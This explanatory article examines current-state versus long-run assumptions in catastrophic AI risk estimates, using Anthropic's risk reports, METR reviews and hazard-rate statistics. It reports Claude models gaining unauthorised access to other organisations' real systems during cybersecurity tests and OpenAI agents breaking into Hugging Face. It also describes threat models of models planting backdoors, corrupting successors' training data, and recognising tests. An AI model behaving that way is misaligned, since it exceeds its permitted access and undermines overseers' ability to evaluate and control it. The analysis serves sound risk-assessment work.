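# Long-run and current-state assumptions in estimates of catastrophic AI risk

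## Current-state and long-run estimates

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk is a judgement of how likely AI is to cause harm on the largest scale, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control, within some period. AI developers make these judgements when deciding whether to release a model, and economists and forecasters make them when debating how fast the technology should advance. An estimate can be a number or a phrase. For example, the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated two of the four dangers it examined "very low but not negligible".

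Any estimate of catastrophic AI risk depends on an assumption about whether conditions will change. For a current-state estimate, the assessor assumes that today's models, safeguards, users and threats will stay the same throughout the period it covers. For a long-run estimate, the assessor averages over the conditions expected during a longer period, including failures, repairs and other changes. Suppose the filter that stops a chatbot from helping with biological weapons broke this morning. An assessor making a current-state estimate for the next year would assume that the filter stays broken all year. An assessor making a long-run estimate would expect engineers to repair it, but would also expect it to break again at some point. One assessor's risk estimate can be several times the other's even if they agree on every fact about the filter.

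The word "catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. Anthropic uses it in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deals separately with laws like California's SB 53 that set specific thresholds for it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how to pace AI development, uses it more narrowly, for an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A pandemic that terrorists started with a chatbot's help could be a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense but would not be one in Gan's, so the probability of one kind of catastrophe cannot be used as an estimate of the other.

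### Hazard rates and probabilities

An estimate's horizon is the future period it covers, such as the coming year or the time until some technical milestone. A probability means little without a horizon, because a 10% chance of catastrophe this year and a 10% chance this century describe very different situations. Comparing estimates with different horizons requires a measure that does not depend on the length of the period.

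That quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries call it the force of mortality, and engineers call it the failure rate. The condition is included because the catastrophe can happen only once. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) calls the loss of human control "absorbing", meaning that it cannot be reversed.

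Hazard adds up. Its sum over the horizon is the cumulative hazard, written H. If the hazard rate is constant, H is the rate multiplied by the length of the horizon; if the rate varies, H is the area under its curve. The probability of catastrophe within the horizon is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718... The exponential comes from counting survivals. Cut the horizon into n short slices of equal hazard. The chance of getting through one slice is 1 − H/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − H/n)^n, which approaches e^(−H) as the slices shrink. So e^(−H) is the probability of surviving the whole horizon, and P is the rest. Gan gives a worked case: a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The answer falls a little short of 12% because the hazard in December counts only if the world got through the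 months before.

The difference between cumulative hazard (H) and probability is too small to matter over short horizons at low rates. For example, H = 0.02 gives a probability of 1.98%. The difference matters much more over long horizons. At a constant hazard of 1% a year, H is 0.1 after ten years and the probability is 9.5%. After a hundred years, H is 1 and the probability is 63%, whereas adding up the annual risks would give 100%.

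An assessor can compare published figures that cover different periods by running the conversion backwards, as H = −ln(1 − P). Gan starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the probability of losing control is 75% over a "takeoff period". That period runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the group expects it to last 18 months at full speed. A probability of 75% corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.39, which is a hazard of 7.7% a month if spread evenly. The group also suggests, again as an example, a cap of 1% a month on the existential risk that any one company may incur. A company that stayed exactly at the cap for 18 months would accumulate H = 0.18, a probability of about 16%.

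That 75% depends on the time horizon. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* both count hazard only during the takeoff period, as the AI Futures Project does. This assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, for example because an AI that surpasses every expert and is still under control can help to align its successors. If that assumption is wrong, the figure covers only part of the risk. A remaining hazard of 1% a year for the following fifty years would add 0.5 to H and raise the total from 75% to 85%.

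### A safeguard that sometimes fails

In this invented example, an AI system has one safeguard against catastrophic misuse, which is down 10% of the time. The hazard is 2% a year while the safeguard is down and 0.1% a year while it works. Of these figures, only the 10% resembles a published one. Anthropic has written that it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks (prompting tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across a whole domain) to be available on 10–20% of days or fewer.

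If the safeguard is down today, a current-state estimate for the coming year is 2%. If it works today, the current-state estimate is 0.1%. The long-run average weights each hazard by the share of time for which it applies:

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.20% + 0.09% = 0.29% a year

More than two thirds of that average comes from the tenth of the time when the safeguard is down. The 0.29% figure describes a long run of days taken together, while the rate on any particular day is either 2% or 0.1%. During an outage, a company with a risk limit of 1% a year would therefore exceed its limit on the current-state figure but be well within it on the long-run figure, even if everyone agreed on the facts about the system.

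Nuclear regulators dealt with the same two kinds of estimate decades ago. In *Potential Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3) of the Maintenance Rule*, Callan (1997) told the heads of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a plant's baseline risk, with no equipment out of service, is low, but that its risk can spike significantly for brief periods during maintenance, even if it complies with every regulation. A yearly average would therefore be of little help in deciding whether to take a second pump out of service on a given day. Callan's staff wanted to require operators to assess the risk before they took equipment out of service. Of 21 sites that inspectors had reported on, five had failed to do so for at least one maintenance job. Callan thought that some of those jobs had left the plant at substantially greater risk than its operators assumed.

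The long-run average holds for the coming years only if the pattern of failure and repair is stationary, meaning that it does not change over time. The invented safeguard fails and recovers repeatedly, but the process is stationary as long as the safeguard is down a tenth of the time and the two hazard rates stay the same. If the downtime gradually rose to 20%, the long-run hazard would rise to 0.48%, and an assessor who kept quoting 0.29% would be wrong even though no single day had looked unusual. A current-state estimate assumes that the safeguard's condition will not change, while the simple average allows for such changes but assumes that the safeguard will keep failing as often and that people will keep repairing it as quickly.

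### How long the present condition lasts

Most of the distance between 2% and 0.29% comes down to persistence: how long the assessor expects the present condition to last. Say that the safeguard is down today and will stay down for d days, and that the long-run average applies for the remainder of the year. The cumulative hazard for the year is

H = 2% × d/365 + 0.29% × (365 − d)/365

An outage of ten days contributes 0.055% and the other 355 days contribute 0.282%, so the year's risk is about 0.34%, close to the long-run figure. If the outage lasts all year, the risk is 2%, the current-state figure. Each further day of outage adds a little under 0.005 percentage points, so a month-long outage brings the year's risk to 0.43% and a ninety-day outage brings it to 0.71%. The current-state and long-run estimates thus correspond to long and short outages in the same formula, and they disagree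 about how long repairs take, on which somebody may have data.

Just after a repair, the safeguard is working, so the hazard drops to 0.1% for a while. The formula simplifies this by moving the hazard straight to the average. If outages occurred regularly, for ten days in every hundred, a year that began with an outage would contain four, and its risk would be 0.31%. The difference from 0.34% is small enough to ignore if the 2% figure is uncertain by a factor of two.

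Finding the safeguard working changes the estimate much less than finding it down, because the long-run average already reflects that it usually works. If it works today and keeps working for ninety days before the average applies, the year's risk is 0.24%, compared with 0.29% for an assessor who did not check.

Some outages last much longer than ten days. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on some contractor chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). With the invented hazard rates, an outage that long would put the year's risk at 1.8%, almost as high as the current-state figure.

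Persistence is long or short relative to the horizon. The table applies the invented rates to three horizons.

| Horizon | Down throughout | Down for ten days, then the average | Long-run average | Working throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.038% | 0.038% | 0.006% | 0.002% |
| One year | 2.0% | 0.34% | 0.29% | 0.1% |
| Ten years | 18% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

A ten-day safeguard outage covers the whole of the coming week, so the long-run average understates that week's risk almost sevenfold. The same outage is too short to change the rounded estimate for the coming decade. An assessor who assumed the outage would last all ten years would report a risk of 18%, which is correct only if nobody repairs the safeguard in that time.

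A real current-state estimate holds the model fixed as well as the safeguards, which leaves out a source of danger. Gan separates "state hazard", which comes from operating a model of a given capability and builds up with every month of use, from "step hazard", which comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. An estimate that holds today's models fixed counts only their state hazard. In the baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, step hazard makes up half of the cumulative hazard over the takeoff period. A current-state estimate made at the start of that period would omit that half, along with the state hazard of every stronger model still to come. This may be appropriate for a horizon of a few weeks, but over several years it amounts to assuming that AI development has stopped.

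### Data, exposure and harm

Besides the horizon, an assessor has to track the observation window, which is the past period that supplies the data, and the period of exposure, during which the system is in use and could start a catastrophe. The assessor also has to track when the harm would occur, which may be after the period of exposure ends.

Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) assesses the risk from the model Claude Opus 4 as of early summer 2025, using evidence up to August 20 of that year. The company asked whether the model might act on its own in ways that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", but gave no date for those outcomes.

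The gap between exposure and harm is widest for sabotage. A model that writes much of a company's code might plant a hidden backdoor this year that a later, more dangerous model uses years afterward. Or it might skew safety research, leading the company to trust a system it should not. In its 2026 report, Anthropic prioritizes the kinds of sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. An assessor who estimates only the probability of a catastrophe within twelve months will miss almost all of this risk, however bad the year's sabotage was.

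Biological weapons involve a shorter lag. Anthropic expects the main route to such a weapon to take months, with a non-expert needing dozens of answers from the model over weeks or longer, so the attack could come long after engineers had closed the loophole that made it possible. The 2% in the invented example is best read as the rate at which an outage starts catastrophes, whenever the deaths occur. The example also counts every day of downtime as equally dangerous, but if an attacker needs weeks of steady help, one outage of ten days is worse than ten outages of a day each. Anthropic says it is not confident that an attacker would need such prolonged help, since one might get a detailed plan in a single sitting and carry it out unaided.

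The observation window is easily confused with the period of exposure because their dates can be close together. An Anthropic risk report published on August 14, 2026, covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web. A reader who applied its ratings to the models in use on the day of publication would have been assuming that nothing important had changed in the intervening month. Similarly, when Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it knew of no highly effective public jailbreak in the previous six months or more, those months were the observation window, and they do not determine how far ahead the finding applies. An assessor who wants to use the finding for the coming year has to argue separately that the coming year will resemble those months.

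## Deciding what the estimate must answer

The current-state and long-run figures for the broken safeguard differ almost sevenfold because they are answers to different questions. An assessor should therefore decide which question to answer, in five steps, before gathering evidence.

1. Name the decision, who will make it, and the alternatives. A company choosing whether to leave a chatbot online while engineers repair its filter needs to know how much riskier that would be than switching the chatbot off.
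2. Choose the horizon. The period of exposure should normally run until the decision-maker can next change course. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but it can never recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it has published for anyone to download. If harm could follow after the exposure ends, the assessor needs a second, longer horizon for the harm.
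3. List what the estimate holds fixed. The assessor can treat the model, the safeguards, the users and the threats separately, for example by keeping today's model but letting its filter fail and recover.
4. Decide whose contribution counts: one model's, one company's or the whole industry's.
5. State the conditions under which the estimate stands.

The third and fifth steps are similar but have different purposes. In the third, the assessor holds something fixed to simplify the estimate, knowing that the assumption may prove false, while in the fifth, the assessor states when readers should stop using the number. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, includes such a condition. It left out harm from use outside the company because only a small set of customers had access to the model, so opening it to everyone would have made the rating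 obsolete even if nothing inside the company had changed.

### Matching the assumption to the decision

A company deciding whether to keep a model online this week needs a current-state estimate. If the hypothetical safeguard is down and will take more than a week to repair, the company should use this week's risk estimate of 0.038%, no matter how well the safeguard works in an average year. That is twice what a limit of 1% a year allows for one week.

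Approving a model for its whole service life requires a long-run estimate because, even if the model stays the same, its safeguards will fail and recover, its users will find new purposes for it, and attackers will learn its weaknesses. For the invented safeguard and a service life of one year, that estimate is the 0.29% average.

A standing rule also needs a long-run estimate, but one that treats the rule as already in force. Say the company adopts a rule that staff must take the model offline within a day of any safeguard failure, and that outages last ten days. The model would then run unprotected for 1% of the time instead of 10%, and the average would be

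0.01 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.02% + 0.09% = 0.11% a year

The rule cuts the risk by more than half but keeps the model offline 9% of the time. An assessor who quoted the old average would miss this benefit. One who made a current-state estimate on a good day would find a hazard of 0.1% and might think the rule pointless.

Neither figure is suitable for planning over decades. Few if any of today's models will still be running in twenty years, so the outage record of today's filter has little bearing on the danger then. A planner has to estimate how the hazard itself will change, as forecasters do when they look ahead to 2050 or 2100.

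### Marginal and absolute risk

The fourth step, deciding whose contribution counts, can change an answer as much as the horizon does. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic distinguished the "marginal" risk of its systems, meaning the risk they add beyond that of other developers' systems, from "absolute" risk. It defined absolute risk as the risk the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework that governs the reports, also uses "absolute" for the risk that remains from a given threat after the company's own mitigations, so readers have to check which meaning applies.

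Suppose that five developers each run a chatbot with a hazard of 0.2% a year from misuse, so the industry's total is 1.0%. One developer shuts its chatbot down, and three quarters of the people who would have misused it go to a rival instead. The total falls only to 0.95%, so the developer's marginal risk is 0.05% a year, although its chatbot accounted for 0.2%. A limit of 0.1% a year would let the developer keep the chatbot running if the limit applied to marginal risk, but not if it applied to the chatbot's own hazard.

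A company's marginal risk also changes over time, even if its own model does not. When a company releases the world's most capable model, an attacker it turns away has no equally good alternative, so the company's marginal risk is close to the full 0.2%. That figure falls as rivals catch up, though the industry's total risk may be rising. A long-run estimate of marginal risk therefore requires a forecast of other companies' models and safeguards, which an assessor inside one company knows least about. Substitution matters less for sabotage, because switching off a model that is tampering with its developer's research does not lead another model to do the tampering instead.

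Anthropic once promised to bring the absolute risk of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It has since dropped that promise, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Under its present policy, the choice between absolute and marginal risk also affects governance. If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and goes ahead largely because its own marginal risk is small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

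### What Anthropic's reports hold fixed

Anthropic's published assessments show most of these choices in practice. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations, and no decision to release a model depended on it. They published it with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

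In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) took some care to hold the safeguards fixed. It sent the main draft to reviewers on August 20 and intended its later edits to clarify the situation as it had existed, without adding new safeguards. It also set out when the conclusions would apply to another model. Claude Opus 4.1 was similar enough to Opus 4 to qualify, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested, were not. Such recognition could undermine the tests the estimate relied on. By the time Anthropic finished the document on October 26, it had models in use that the rating did not cover.

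The February 2026 report had a wider scope. Anthropic assessed its activities as a whole, including models run only internally, though it concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6. The August report covered the situation on July 15, thirty days before publication, the longest gap the policy allows. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, points out that July 15 was before the release of Claude Opus 5. The August report's analysis of misalignment (an AI acting against its developer's intentions) dealt mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

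| Published | Main models assessed | Rating for sabotage or misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August estimate covered only misalignment in present models, including the ways those models might make future models misaligned. Two of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic examined involve later models. In one, a model leaves a hidden backdoor for a later model, and in the other, it corrupts the data on which Anthropic trains later models.

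An estimate of that kind holds the models fixed but cannot hold the rest of the world fixed. Its structure can be written as

R = s × u × B

where s is the probability that a present model carries out a successful act of sabotage, u is the proportion by which the sabotage raises the chance of a later catastrophe, and B is the chance of that catastrophe without it. At Anthropic's threshold for priority, an increase of half, u = 0.5. If s is 1% and B is 5% (both invented), R is 0.025%. If B is 20%, R is 0.1%. Two assessors could agree completely about the present model and still differ fourfold, because B depends on models that nobody has built yet.

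Anthropic does not put numbers into such a formula. It wrote in the pilot that it did not understand the pathways well enough to reach a consensus on a precise probability. In August it broke the risk down in a similar way, into how likely each kind of misalignment was, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the company would fail to prevent. The second factor depends on the future much as B does. A rating of "low" for present models therefore includes a judgement about the long run, even if that judgement is unstated.

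Comparisons of risks with benefits can also mix time periods. In February, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI "to date" passed a cost-benefit test because they kept the company in a position to do several potentially beneficial things. Many of those benefits lie in the future, whereas the ratings describe the risk from present models. An assessor who counts ten years of benefits from continuing to compete should also count ten years of risk, including the risk from models the company would build in that time.

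### From "very low" to "low"

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating in August. As thezvi relates it, the company thought its arguments taken together still supported "very low", but chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it a real connection. According to the same LessWrong post, Anthropic also became less confident in one of its supporting arguments after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

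Anthropic made the July disclosure after the coverage date but before it published the report. Its policy allows it to include such late information but doesn't guarantee that the information will be complete. This is sensible, because the company shouldn't publish a rating it already believes is out of date. But it means the August rating doesn't describe only the situation on July 15.

The change also doesn't show that Claude models became more dangerous between February and August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, in January 2026, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report. Anthropic found it only after disclosing the other three, when it was assembling transcripts for METR and came across a set that its first search had missed. So when Anthropic rated the risk from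 Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" in February, it didn't know that an early version had already broken into a real system.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is somewhat reassuring about the past, and it makes the February rating look less wrong than the late discovery alone would suggest. But even a current-state estimate can reflect only what the assessor knows about the present, and this assessor did not know about an event that had happened weeks earlier.

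The four ratings are also not a consistent series, because Anthropic changed its definition of the danger. In February it counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of harm, but in April and August it excluded "honest mistakes". The August rating was higher even though it left out a source of harm that the February rating included. Reading the ratings as a measured trend would mean comparing different models under different definitions, assessed with different evidence.

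### METR's reviews

METR has questioned Anthropic's reasoning more than its ratings. In February, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR saw some additional material that Anthropic had not published, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, which leaves open whether the rating was right.

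One of METR's objections was that Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff about the next three months. Employees know the models well, but they are judging their employer's products and perhaps their own work. Three months is also too short a period, because Anthropic's policy allows six months between risk reports. Even if every employee answered correctly, the survey would cover only half the time readers might have to rely on the rating. METR also noted that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that needed its own assessment.

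The August misalignment section went to different reviewers at METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi's heading for the review was that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

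Reviewers who work only from a developer's own account can check whether its argument is consistent, but not whether a monitoring system ran when the developer believed it did. A current-state estimate depends on facts of that sort. Jurkovic and colleagues expected to work under different terms in future, as Anthropic had since announced deeper access for outside evaluators.

### The case for each assumption

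The best argument for a current-state estimate is that somebody can check it. An inspector with access to a company's records can establish which models were in use on July 15, which filters were running and who was exempt from them. Anthropic requires its reports to set out the mitigations in place on the coverage date, so it cannot take credit for safeguards it only plans to build. If the description is false, it is also clear who got it wrong. A company that says its risk will average an acceptable level over five years can put off being held to that claim for most of the period.

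Checking claims about the present takes a lot of work, though. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says the pilot took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Even a large company can overlook problems in its own operations, as happened when the contractor chats ran without bioweapon filters for eleven months. A checkable estimate is not much safer to rely on than a forecast until someone has checked it.

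The argument for a long-run estimate is that some changes are foreseeable, and an assessor who leaves them out ignores evidence. In the pilot, Anthropic expected that models might fairly soon be able to deliberately subvert many of its tests and safeguards. In April it admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it judged tolerable for Mythos Preview but not for more capable models. In August it said one limitation of its analysis was that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. All three warnings are relevant to whether to keep building stronger models, but a rating of present models does not directly reflect any of them.

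A long-run estimate should also be steadier. An assessor who had assumed in February that a few serious incidents were still undiscovered would have had less reason to change the rating when some were found. But an assessor can also use a long-run average to excuse a failure that is happening now. Anthropic's policy leaves some room for this. The company commits to making a strong attempt to ensure that "ongoing (as opposed to temporary) changes" to its safeguards do not significantly increase risk. The distinction is reasonable for a filter that fails for an afternoon. To apply it to longer failures, the company would have to say when a lapse stops being temporary.

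### When models change faster than reports

Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, and each report describes conditions as of a date up to thirty days before publication. Those conditions can be about seven months old by the time the next report appears. Anthropic's four assessments from October 2025 to August 2026 each had a different main model.

Suppose, for example, that the hazard is 0.2% a year on the coverage date and doubles every six months as new models come into use. The company publishes a month later and then waits six months before it reports again. Between the reports, the hazard rises from 0.22% to 0.45% and averages 0.32%, while readers still have the figure of 0.2%. Reporting every three months lowers the average to 0.27%, but the current-state figure is still too low for the whole time that readers use it.

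As a partial remedy, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, and within thirty days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The April update on Mythos Preview was one such analysis, published between the February and August reports. This is a good use of a current-state estimate, because the rating applies to models up to a given level of danger and a stronger model calls for a new one. It works only if Anthropic recognises when a model is significantly more capable or dangerous, because the company makes that judgement itself.

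The remedy does not work for broken safeguards. Anthropic generally reports changes and lapses in its mitigations in the next risk report, so a reader could rely for months on a description of a filter that was no longer running. Someone deciding whether to keep a model online this week needs the company's live monitoring, even if the last report is recent.

Frequent current-state estimates also leave nobody responsible for the total risk over time. Suppose a company accepts a 0.1% risk in each reporting period, and each report is correct that the risk before the next one is very low. At two to four reports a year, a decade has 20 to 40 periods, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2% to 4%. A board that would have rejected a 4% risk at the outset could end up accepting it 0.1% at a time, unless it had also set a limit for the decade.

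## Estimating a rate from a short record

The examples so far treat hazard rates as known, but an assessor usually has to estimate them from a few months of data with few events or none. An assessor with a record like Anthropic's, which covers at least six months with no known highly effective public jailbreak, has to infer a yearly rate from a period with no known events. Older data would add events, but from different models and safeguards.

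A short record helps only with fairly common events, such as jailbreaks, filter outages and break-ins. Catastrophes are so rare that an assessor with no other evidence would need a record of about 300 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the hazard is below 1% a year. The examples below therefore count serious safeguard failures. To estimate the hazard of catastrophe from their rate, the assessor also has to estimate how often such a failure leads to catastrophe.

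### Zero events in six months

Suppose that a company has recorded no serious safeguard failure in six months. Four common methods give four different yearly figures.

| Method | Calculation | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0 ÷ 0.5 | 0 |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior | (0 + 0.5) ÷ 0.5 | 1 |
| Posterior mean, flat prior | (0 + 1) ÷ 0.5 | 2 |
| 95% upper bound, rule of three | 3 ÷ 0.5 | 6 |

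All four methods assume that failures follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently at a constant rate λ. The chance of no failures in T years is then e^(−λT), the same survival formula as for catastrophes.

The raw rate is the number of events divided by the time, and it doesn't account for luck. If the true rate is one failure a year, 61% of half-years will contain no failure, and even at two a year, 37% will. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), a study of disturbances on a power grid, included generators that had never tripped (disconnected suddenly) in a four-year record. A raw rate of zero would have removed them from the risk calculation, however large they were.

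The rule of three gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with a record with no events. This is the rate λ at which the chance of seeing no events in time T is 5%. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/T. For separate trials, such as patients or test prompts, the bound on the probability of an event after n trials without one is about 3/n. The exact calculation in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) requires 299 trials without an event to bound the probability at 1%.

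The 95% level is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives medical researchers a formula that works at any level. For the half-year with no failures, the upper bound would be 4.6 failures a year at the 90% level and 1.4 at the 50% level.

An upper bound on a rate is a poor estimate of it. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that first appeared after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of them look more common than they are. If the trials had included only 300 people, a side effect that affects one patient in 100,000 would get an upper bound of one in 100. Likewise, a company that planned for six safeguard failures a year would be planning for close to the highest rate consistent with its record.

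### Why the prior decides the answer

The two remaining methods are Bayesian. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a distribution showing how plausible each rate was before the record came in, and updates it with the record to get a posterior. If the prior belongs to the gamma family, it works like an imaginary earlier record of α events in β years. With n real events in T years, the posterior mean is

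(α + n) / (β + T)

A flat prior treats every rate as equally plausible and corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0. The Jeffreys prior favours low rates. It is proportional to 1/√λ and corresponds to α = 0.5 and β = 0. When n is zero, the numerator of the formula comes entirely from the prior, and the half-year without events contributes only the 0.5 in the denominator. Doubling α therefore doubles the estimate.

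The prior matters less as events accumulate. With 20 failures in ten years, the raw rate is 2 per year, the Jeffreys mean is 2.05 and the flat mean is 2.1. In the power-grid study, the estimate for a source that had tripped 53 times depended almost entirely on the data, while the estimates for wind farms with no trips depended mostly on the prior.

Whether a prior is flat depends on how the assessor describes the safeguard, because a prior that is flat for the failure rate is not flat for the average time between failures. The Jeffreys prior gives consistent answers either way, which is why *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) recommends it. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) compares both with another supposedly objective prior, proportional to 1/λ. That prior is useless for a record without events, because the posterior has infinite area near zero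 and so has no mean. Semkow (2023), who studied detectors that register no counts, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics and preferred a different prior, based on maximum entropy. The choice between estimates of one and two failures a year is therefore partly a convention.

A prior based on evidence is usually better. The power-grid study used separate priors for six classes of equipment, such as nuclear plants and wind farms. Atwood's (2014) review of methods for equipment that has never failed also favours borrowing data from similar equipment, which often gives more accurate results than a supposedly uninformative prior. If comparable safeguards have failed once every two years, and the assessor gives that evidence the weight of two years' data, then α = 1 and β = 2, and the failure-free half-year lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.4 failures a year. An assessor who thought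 the safeguard much weaker might start from two failures in half a year, and the same record would lower that estimate from 4 to 2 a year.

A prior can have the correct mean and still produce misleading estimates. In *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024), a simulated event had a true probability of one in 1,000, and the prior's mean was also one in 1,000. The resulting intervals contained the true probability only about 10% of the time, because the prior put most of its weight on probabilities far smaller than its mean.

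Reporting only the posterior mean also hides how little the assessor knows. *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) points out that after zero events with a flat prior, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1/T, while the most probable rate is zero. For the quiet half-year, the mean and standard deviation are therefore both 2 events per year. The 95% point of the same distribution is 6, which matches the rule of three, and with the Jeffreys prior it is 3.8. These intervals are also approximate. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) tested 68% intervals on counts that included unrelated background events and found that they contained the true value more or less than 68% of the time, depending on that value.

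### What a quiet record covers

A record can also show zero events because nobody was looking for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. Similarly, *Missing data as data* notes that a report of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents is much stronger evidence than the same report from 10%.

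If the company detects only a share d of failures, its bound becomes 3/(dT). Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models found three of the four cases it now knows about. An assessor who expected to catch three quarters of failures would have to count six months with no detected failures as four and a half, which raises the bound from 6 to 8 failures a year. If the company caught only a quarter of failures, the bound would be 24 a year.

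The record for a given danger also starts only when the danger becomes possible. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for estimating catastrophic risks from AI, allows each kind of event its own starting date and divides the number of events by the time since then. Suppose a company has run chatbots for four years without a serious incident but first let them operate other people's computers three months ago. For incidents that depend on this access, the bound is 12 a year, whereas dividing by the whole four years would give 0.75.

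### How far back to look

Older data reduce the effect of chance on the estimate, but they also bias it towards past rates if the rate has been changing. Suppose the present rate is λ failures a year and has been rising by g each year. An assessor estimates it by counting the failures in the last T years and dividing by T.

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, which here is about λT. Dividing the count by T divides its variance by T², leaving λ/T. As for the drift, the middle of the window lies T/2 years in the past, when the rate was lower by gT/2, so the estimate is too low by that amount on average. Adding the variance to the square of this bias gives the mean squared error:

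E = λ/T + g²T²/4

A longer window makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The error is smallest where the derivative, −λ/T² + g²T/2, is zero, so the best window is

T = (2λ/g²)^(1/3)

For λ = 4, that is 2 years if the rate drifts by 1 a year and 0.8 years if it drifts by 4. The same formula applies to a falling rate, but the estimate is then too high. The table gives the typical error, √E, for a falling rate that has now reached 4 failures a year. The figures are approximate because the formula uses the present rate for the variance throughout.

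| Window | Error with a drift of 1 a year | Error with a drift of 4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 years | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 4 years | 2.2 | 8.1 |

With fast drift, even if the assessor uses the best window, the estimate is typically off by 2.7 on a true rate of 4.

Other statistical work leads to the same compromise. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) found that when conditions can drift by a limited amount in each period, the best window is proportional to the drift rate to the power of minus two thirds, as in the formula above. If the drift is eight times as fast, the window should be a quarter as long. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026), on error ranges for forecasts, also finds that the best window is longer than the latest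 observation and shorter than the full record.

The formula is hard to apply because it requires λ, which the assessor is trying to estimate, and g, which is even harder to measure. An assessor who put in the raw rate from a quiet half-year would get a best window of zero. The sensible course is to try several plausible values and, if these give different windows, to lean towards the shorter one, because doubling the best window raises the mean squared error by 67%, while halving it raises the error by 42%. In *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026), where a model gradually forgets old data, the penalty for underestimating the drift likewise grows faster than the penalty for overestimating it.

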